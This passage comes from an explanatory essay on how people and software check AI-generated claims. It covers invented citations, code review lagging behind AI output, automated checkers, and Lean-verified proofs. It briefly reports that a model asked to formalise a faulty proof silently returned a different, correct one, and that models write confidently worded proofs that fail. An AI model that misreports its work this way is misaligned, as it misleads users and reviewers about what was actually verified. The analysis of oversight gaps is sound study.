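Publishers are also slow to correct fabricated references once they are discovered. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. Meanwhile, other authors copy the references. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that Google Scholar lists only because papers cite them, and that nobody can link to a real publication. Someone who searches for such a title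 will find it listed and may conclude that the work exists. Ansari traced one invented NeurIPS reference to an earlier version of another paper, where it had since been corrected. He suspects that a model had learned the reference from the earlier version.

Invented references have also reached government and the courts. Ansari mentions corrections to a US government report and a 98,000 Australian dollar refund from the consultancy Deloitte. Zhao and colleagues cite a *New York Times* story from April 2026 in which a leading law firm said AI had caused errors in a court filing. Individual cases like these don't show how common such errors are. Zhao and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in these fields than in science, because no database lists the factual claims in a policy memo the way library catalogues list papers.

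### Real sources that do not support the claim

A citation to a real source that doesn't support the sentence is harder for a checker to catch. Zhao and colleagues consider this error more common than invented references. It was common before language models too. About one quotation in six in medical papers is wrong in some way.

To catch a sentence that its source doesn't support, the checker has to open the source, find the relevant passage and compare the two. Even the graduate students in the TROVE study, who had all the documents and plenty of time, often disagreed about which sentences were the sources.

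Human ratings suggest a large problem with AI citations. The two library staff who rated answers for Saxena and colleagues rejected between a fifth and a third of them. Nearly all the answers came from one small model, however, so the result is weak evidence about today's best search tools.

Even deciding whether a reference is real can take judgment. Topaz and colleagues describe a reference to "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID". The real article has a much longer title about the transition to early adulthood for people with intellectual disabilities. They attributed the difference to careless shortening and didn't count the reference as invented. To check whether the article supports the claim it is cited for, a reviewer would also have to read it and decide whether its findings apply to the people the citing sentence describes.

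People's own accounts of their checking are a weak guide to how carefully they do it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 89 per cent of surveyed software developers say they check whether AI comments on the code they are reviewing are valid. The dental paper also said that its references had been verified. When an invented reference survives, nobody has looked it up properly, perhaps because they trusted fluent text too much or lacked time.

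### Errors without a motive

In 2023, Gordon and colleagues suggested another reason AI text might be harder to check. Someone who checks a summary by a human author has some idea what the author was trying to do and what mistakes people usually make. If the bus company's press officer had written the council's briefing, a checker would look hardest at the figures that flatter the company. A language model may get the flattering figure right and a street name wrong, and Gordon and colleagues point out that nobody can attribute such an error to a motive.

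The idea came from a one-day workshop at Microsoft and remains a conjecture. A fair test would give two groups of people the same text containing mistakes, tell one group that a person wrote it and the other that a machine did, and compare how many mistakes each group found.

Later work does suggest that a checker can replace the lost cue with another, because AI errors have patterns even though they have no motive. The company that worked with *Nature* had two AI models generate 20,000 artificial papers to learn which citation errors such models usually make. Zhao and colleagues found that the real researchers named in invented references are disproportionately those who are already prominent. Someone who knows this should be more suspicious when a famous name is attached to an unfamiliar title, whereas most readers are probably less suspicious.

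### Twice the output

Even good checkers can fall behind, and the best evidence of this comes from software. Programmers at most companies submit each code change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the product. In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

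Pull requests per active developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

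For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. People commented on about 65 of these, up from 39, but the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers skip AI-written code because it looks polished. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61 per cent of AI-written pull requests in popular public projects had no recorded review, though somebody may have read them without commenting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, typically by 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that work by four of five AI agents drew more comments than human work.

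He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for their size. After the mandate, those labelled as AI were as likely as the others to get a human review, and received about 9 per cent more comments. Reviewers didn't seem to trust AI code more, but they had far more code to read, and AI eventually wrote about 90 per cent of it.

### Why a flat error count proves little

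The company's usual signs of trouble changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out a slower decline.

A flat revert rate may mean that the code was sound. It may also mean that people found fewer of the faults, because somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it. Roughly,

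share reverted = share faulty × chance that someone notices the fault and reverts the change.

If 4 per cent of code changes are faulty and developers notice and revert half of them, the revert rate is 2 per cent. If the faulty share doubles to 8 per cent and developers notice and revert only a quarter, the rate is still 2 per cent. Developers might well notice a smaller share of faults in a company where people review less of the code. A manager can't tell from the revert rate alone whether faults have become more common and developers are missing more of them.

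Errors should be easier to notice in code than in prose. A program has to run, and a bad change may fail a test, cause a crash or lead to customer complaints. A briefing that gives a figure as 18 per cent when the true figure is 12 causes no such failure. Software companies also keep a detailed history of who reviewed each change, which few offices do for their reports. If people fall behind in checking code, they will probably find it harder to keep up with checking prose.

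Publishers had acted on only about 45 of the 2,810 medical papers with invented references. Counting corrections would therefore greatly underestimate how common invented references are.

The company was also unusual in that it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so He and colleagues regard its productivity gain as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average. Reviewers at other companies may therefore face less pressure.

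### The backlog

Unchecked text can accumulate quickly. If a council's systems write 1,000 new claims a day and its staff can check 300, the backlog grows by 700 a day and reaches 21,000 after 30 days. Even if the systems then stopped writing, the staff would need another 70 days to catch up. Doubling the staff from the start would still leave 12,000 unchecked claims after 30 days.

The council could hold each document until someone has checked it, which would make the backlog visible as delay, or publish without checking, which would leave no visible queue. A study by He and colleagues found some of both at one company. AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to completion, and the company kept pace mainly by routing work around human reviewers.

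### Checking what matters most

Defenders of later checking can reply that most of those 21,000 claims don't need to be checked. Gordon and colleagues say that how people check AI output should depend partly on how much harm an error could do. A wrong formula that may do no harm in a rough analysis could be disastrous in an important business decision. If only 200 of the 1,000 daily claims are important, a staff that can check 300 a day can check them all with time left over.

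But someone first has to sort the claims. The staff have 30 hours a day, enough for 300 checks at six minutes each. If sorting takes half a minute per claim, it uses a little over 8 of those hours, and the rest is enough to check all 200 consequential claims. If sorting takes a full minute, the staff have time to check only 133, and the backlog of consequential claims grows by 67 a day. If the sorters wrongly mark one consequential claim in ten as trivial, 600 such claims go unchecked every month.

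There is good evidence that people can direct their checks towards likely errors. The software flagged 2,950 papers for Sakai and colleagues, and 694 of them had at least two suspicious references. Checking only those 694, less than a quarter of the total, would have found 172 of the 295 papers with an invented reference. Naddaf and Quill's reporters checked only 100 of 4,000 papers and found 65 bad ones.

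But both searches looked for likely errors, which may not be the consequential ones. Sometimes errors are both. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that invented references were 57 per cent more common in review articles than in other medical papers, and doctors' guidelines often rest on such reviews. A publisher with little time could sensibly check review articles first.

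There is much less evidence on sorting by consequence. In the *Level Up!* survey, 25 per cent of developers used AI to decide which changes to look at most closely, and 13 per cent used it to choose between pull requests. These figures measure adoption, not whether the method helps people catch more of the serious faults. The survey's results also don't support the idea that AI review solves the problem of keeping up.

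A claim's consequences can also change after the check. When the council's briefing was only background reading, a sorter could reasonably have classed the 18 per cent figure as trivial. If the council later uses that figure to justify spending a million pounds on bus lanes, somebody has to remember that nobody checked it.

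## How far automated checking closes the gap

The council's backlog grew because only people were checking. Language models, which greatly increased the amount of text to check, can also read a claim, look for sources and judge whether they agree with it. Thousands of copies can do this at once, at low cost. Anyone who wants to leave the evidence until later therefore has a good answer to the calculation based on six minutes per claim.

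*Design Sketches* (2025), by Forethought, a research group concerned with the transition to advanced AI, roughly estimates the cost of software that would check every sentence as somebody reads it. A person reads about 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each page. If the software calls a model five times per sentence and uses 1,000 tokens per call, it uses 3 million tokens an hour. At December 2025 prices, that would cost at least a dollar, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars with a better model.

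At $100 for 600 sentences, automated checking costs about 17 cents a sentence, compared with $3 for a person who earns $30 an hour and spends six minutes on each. Forethought thinks constant checking would be too expensive for most individual readers but could easily be worth the money for text that many people read or that matters a lot. The estimate is loose, and 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, won't cover a long source document. Automated checking would still be cheaper than a person at ten times the price, but how often it is right is a harder question.

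### Five steps, and what goes wrong at each

An automated checker typically works through a text in five steps.

1. **Split the text into claims.** "The new bus lanes have cut journey times on Route 9 by 18 per cent" contains two claims: that journey times fell, and that the lanes caused the fall. If the software extracts only the first, the traffic office's data will confirm it and nobody will test the second.
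2. **Restore missing context.** The next sentence might begin, "They have also made buses more punctual." If the software replaces "they" with "bus lanes" instead of "the new bus lanes on Route 9", it will test a general claim that the council never made.
3. **Find sources.** When a search misses a good source, the software flags a sound claim. A search can also turn up a page that another AI tool based on the briefing, or the one study in twenty that happens to agree.
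4. **Judge support.** The software has to decide whether the source gives good reason to accept the claim. GPT-4o often mistook inferences for compressions in the TROVE study, and the automatic check that Abbas and colleagues tested missed contradictions.
5. **Report the result.** A green tick may mean that the *Courier* printed the figure or that the figure is right. A red flag may mean that a source contradicts the claim or that the search found nothing. A busy official will probably not ask which.

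These errors add up. If the software catches a bad claim only when all of the first four steps succeed, and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time independently of the others, it catches 81 per cent of bad claims. For it to catch 90 per cent, each step has to succeed about 97.4 per cent of the time.

Software has done best at finding references to works that don't exist, where it can skip most of these steps and search for a title. Even there, how reliable a flag is depends on how suspicious a paper must look to be counted. *Nature*'s reporters looked only at the most suspicious papers and confirmed three-quarters of those they could settle, while the study of language-processing conferences followed up every flagged paper and confirmed one in ten.

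### Ten thousand claims

The accuracy of the flags also depends on how many claims are unsupported. Suppose the council's systems have written 10,000 claims, of which 200 are unsupported, and that an automated checker catches 90 per cent of those 200 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

Out of 10,000 claims, the automated checker flags 180 of the 200 bad ones and 490 of the 9,800 good ones, and misses 20 bad ones. If people review only the 670 flagged claims, at six minutes each, their work falls by 93 per cent, from 1,000 hours to 67. But 73 per cent of the flags are false alarms, because there are 49 times as many good claims as bad ones, and even a 5 per cent error rate among the good claims produces many flags.

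The checker is much better at clearing claims. Only 20 of the 9,330 claims it passes are bad, or about one in 470. If the bad claims are spread at random over reports of eighty claims each, 20 per cent of the reports have no bad claims before the check. If people then correct every bad claim the checker flags, the share rises to 85 per cent, a far larger improvement than checking five claims per report would give.

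The improvement depends on reviewers taking the flags seriously. A reviewer who has just dismissed three false alarms may not look hard at the fourth flag. If reviewers recognise only 70 per cent of the bad claims the software flags (another invented figure), 74 bad claims remain, and only 55 per cent of the reports contain none.

When a model makes fewer unsupported claims, a larger share of the checker's flags are false alarms. If 20 claims in 10,000 are unsupported instead of 200, the same checker raises 517 flags, and only 18 of them, about one in 29, are right.

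The council also has to find out whether its checker catches 90 per cent of errors. It can't tell from the flags, because the missed errors are among the claims that passed. If people examine a random 300 of the 9,330 passed claims, which takes 30 hours, they will find no errors about half the time. If they find none, the rule of three lets the council be fairly confident that no more than 1 per cent of the passed claims, or 93, are wrong. The checker's catch rate could still be as low as 66 per cent (180 out of 273). Planting known errors in a test text would give a tighter estimate for less work, provided that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

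### Adding a second checker

The council could run a second checker on the same text. If its errors are independent of the first one's, it will miss about 2 of the 20 bad claims that the first one missed. If it has the same weaknesses, it will miss all 20.

| Arrangement | Bad claims flagged | Good claims flagged | Bad claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 180 | 490 | 20 |
| Two independent checkers, flag if either objects | 198 | about 956 | 2 |
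| Two independent checkers, flag only if both object | 162 | about 25 | 38 |
| Two checkers with identical errors | 180 | 490 | 20 |

Flagging every claim that either checker rejects catches another 18 bad claims but nearly doubles the number of false alarms. Flagging only the claims that both reject removes almost all the false alarms but misses 38 bad claims. The better choice depends on how much harm a missed claim does compared with taking six minutes of somebody's time.

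Real checkers will usually fall somewhere between independence and identity. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical, the number of bad claims that both miss is

200 × (0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9) = 2 + 18ρ.

With ρ at 0.5, they miss 11, so the second checker removes about half of the remaining errors instead of nine-tenths.

Two checkers are likely to miss some of the same bad claims, because developers train language models on much the same public text and build some new models out of existing ones. Two quite different models will also make the same mistake if both use a search engine that ranks a wrong page first. In Khan and Bhuyan's planting test, three search agents built from Qwen2.5 moved their citations about as often as Qwen2.5 did, but similar rates don't show that they did so on the same questions. To measure the overlap, the council needs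 to run both checkers on claims it already knows to be bad and count how many of the first checker's misses the second also misses.

Agreement between the checkers is a poor substitute for such a test. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. The council could do the same with its checkers. If they are independent, the second flags 162 of the 180 bad claims that the first found, or 90 per cent. That suggests a total of 180 / 0.9 = 200 bad claims. The two checkers have found 198 between them, so the estimate is that about 2 are left, which is correct.

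With ρ at 0.5, the second checker flags 171 of the 180 bad claims the first one flagged, or 95 per cent. Together they find 189, and the estimated total is about 189.5. The council would conclude that at most one bad claim remained, when there were 11. If the checkers made identical errors, the estimate would be that none remained, when there were 20. As the checkers share more errors, they miss more bad claims, but the estimated number missed falls.

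### Forethought's plan for tracing claims

A checker of this kind deals mostly with support. Forethought also proposes a system for the other links, called "provenance tracing", which would let readers tap on a claim in an article, a paper or an AI answer and see where it came from.

Software would break documents into single claims and tag each with its context, how original it is, and whether it states a fact or an opinion. It would follow each claim's citations from document to document, inferring probable links where citations were missing. It would then score each source's reliability, looking for circular citations and allowing for conflicts of interest. A public database would store the assessments and their old versions, and let people endorse or dispute individual links.

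For the Route 9 figure, such a system could show immediately that the *Courier* and the *Evening Post* had both used the bus company's press release. Greenberg had to go through hundreds of papers to establish something similar about β amyloid. If software could trace every widely repeated number this way, it would be much easier to find out where a number came from and whether the sources repeating it are independent.

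Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but lists several unsolved problems. Language models make mistakes, and these accumulate when one model works on another's output. If software traces each link correctly 95 per cent of the time, it gets a whole chain of five links right only 77 per cent of the time. Tracing everything would be expensive. The system would have many parts and would be most useful once it covered a lot of text, so its builders would get little feedback while it was small. Credibility scores are more a matter of opinion than citations are, so people would have to trust whoever designed the scores. Forethought is also unsure whether enough people care.

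The plan also has a gap for AI-generated text. Forethought says that tracing a claim back through a model's answer may be possible only with some kinds of system, such as retrieval-augmented generation, and with help from the company that runs it. If the company won't help, the software could treat an answer without sources as weak evidence, which might encourage companies to produce answers that others can audit. So even this plan for tracing claims afterwards would work best if AI companies recorded their models' sources when they generated the text. Where they hadn't, the software's result would be a guess at the probable source, like the checker's when eight bus-lane reports all say the same thing.

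### Proofs that anyone can rerun

Automated checking works best on text that contains all the evidence for its claims. A *proof assistant* such as Lean is a program in which a person or a model writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small part of the program, the kernel, then tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it, and anybody can rerun the test years later.

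Lean lets an author type "sorry" in place of a missing step and fill the step in later. An author can cheat by leaving a "sorry" in the proof or by adding an unproved assumption as an axiom. A reviewer can look for both, since a finished proof should contain no "sorry" and no extra axioms.

Somebody still has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the claim in the prose. Suppose a paper claims to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody had proved for centuries, but the formal version mistakenly covers only even numbers above 2 and below 4. No such numbers exist, so the formal theorem is trivially true and Lean would accept a proof of it immediately. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalisation, software likewise verifies submitted solutions automatically, but new problems go through careful review before they are added to the benchmark.

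Even when the theorem matches, the argument may not. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That is wrong, as one can see by setting x to 0, where p(x) is 1 and the product is −1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It returned a correct proof instead, using the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. A user who saw only that the translation had passed might think that her own argument was sound.

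The Lean proof strongly supports the theorem but doesn't show that the written argument would have established it. The same thing seems to have happened on a much larger scale in September 2026. OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and published a paper and a Lean proof.

Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper's written proof with the Lean code and found that they differ. One lemma in the paper bounds certain derivatives of a function using four further derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker and can't confirm the paper's version. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code supports the theorem, and that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other. They don't claim that the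 paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

Lean has not checked the four-derivative lemma. This matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma in her own work, but hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. That rules out a translator that is right about every possible text, but one could still be right about most ordinary papers. Their own evidence gives some reason for optimism. GPT-6 Astra found the extra derivative in under four minutes and identified the lines of code, although they had first told it that they suspected a mismatch in that lemma.

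### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They fall into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, about 156 main results have a Lean proof and about 216 don't.

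Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs. One would expect this if formal proofs work, but the three papers count as one piece of evidence because the same error affected them all.

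Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data, not polished papers, and accepts that some results without a formal proof may be flawed. The company has promised to add more Lean proofs. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, it will also publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public, so later readers will be able to see what changed.

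OpenAI had been stricter in August, when it published ten results. Each came with a formal proof that a machine could recheck, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). OpenAI took responsibility for the results' correctness in its own paper, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. With 722 manuscripts, formal proof has fallen behind the writing, much as human review did at the software company.

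Optimists see the small number of withdrawals as good news. thezvi argues that the model's own verification must be pretty good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and have found few. This argument is fairly strong for the most famous results, which experts rushed to read. It is weaker for the others, because an error goes unnoticed until someone competent reads the paper closely.

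*Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and just one had a Lean proof. Another mathematician found even the list of abstracts overwhelming. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that Lean hasn't checked, which are the majority.

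Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. Knowing the number of failures helps readers estimate how many of the claimed solutions are wrong, though it doesn't matter for a theorem with a sound Lean proof. Suppose the model correctly solved 400 of the 4,000 problems, and its own checks wrongly accepted 2 per cent of the 3,600 failed attempts. (The 400 and the 2 per cent are invented.) OpenAI would then have 472 apparent solutions, of which 72, or about 15 per cent, would be wrong.

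Language models can produce convincing proofs that fail. In early 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. They tested the leading AI systems of the time, which produced confidently worded proofs for all ten, but The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that only two survived expert review. The model behind the October manuscripts is much stronger, so this result doesn't indicate its error rate.

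An ordinary chatbot may not be able to check such work. The mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the headline results, and it called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. This may have been a correct warning, or a false alarm from a weaker model that couldn't follow a stronger one's proof. Lean can settle such a disagreement because whether a proof passes doesn't depend on how clever its author was. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that an independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted wants AI companies to supply formal proofs whenever possible.

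### Claims about the world

A proof assistant such as Lean can do very little for the council's briefing. Suppose the average journey on Route 9 took 50 minutes before the bus lanes opened and takes 41 minutes now. Lean can prove that 41 is 18 per cent less than 50, but not that the journeys took 50 and 41 minutes, because those times come from measurement. A Lean proof of the council's sentence would have to include both times as assumptions, and Lean would accept the proof even if they were wrong.

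For such claims, an automated checker has to look for evidence outside the text. It can compare the figure with the traffic office's data, which may settle the matter in seconds. But if the traffic office only republished the bus company's number, an automated check is no better than a manual one, and repeating it adds no evidence. Somebody would have to time the buses or find records from when they ran.

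The sentence about residents' views at the March meeting is harder still to check. Without minutes, the checker will report that it found no source, whether the sentence is true or false. The council would have to ask someone who attended, which is easier if whoever wrote the briefing recorded who was there.
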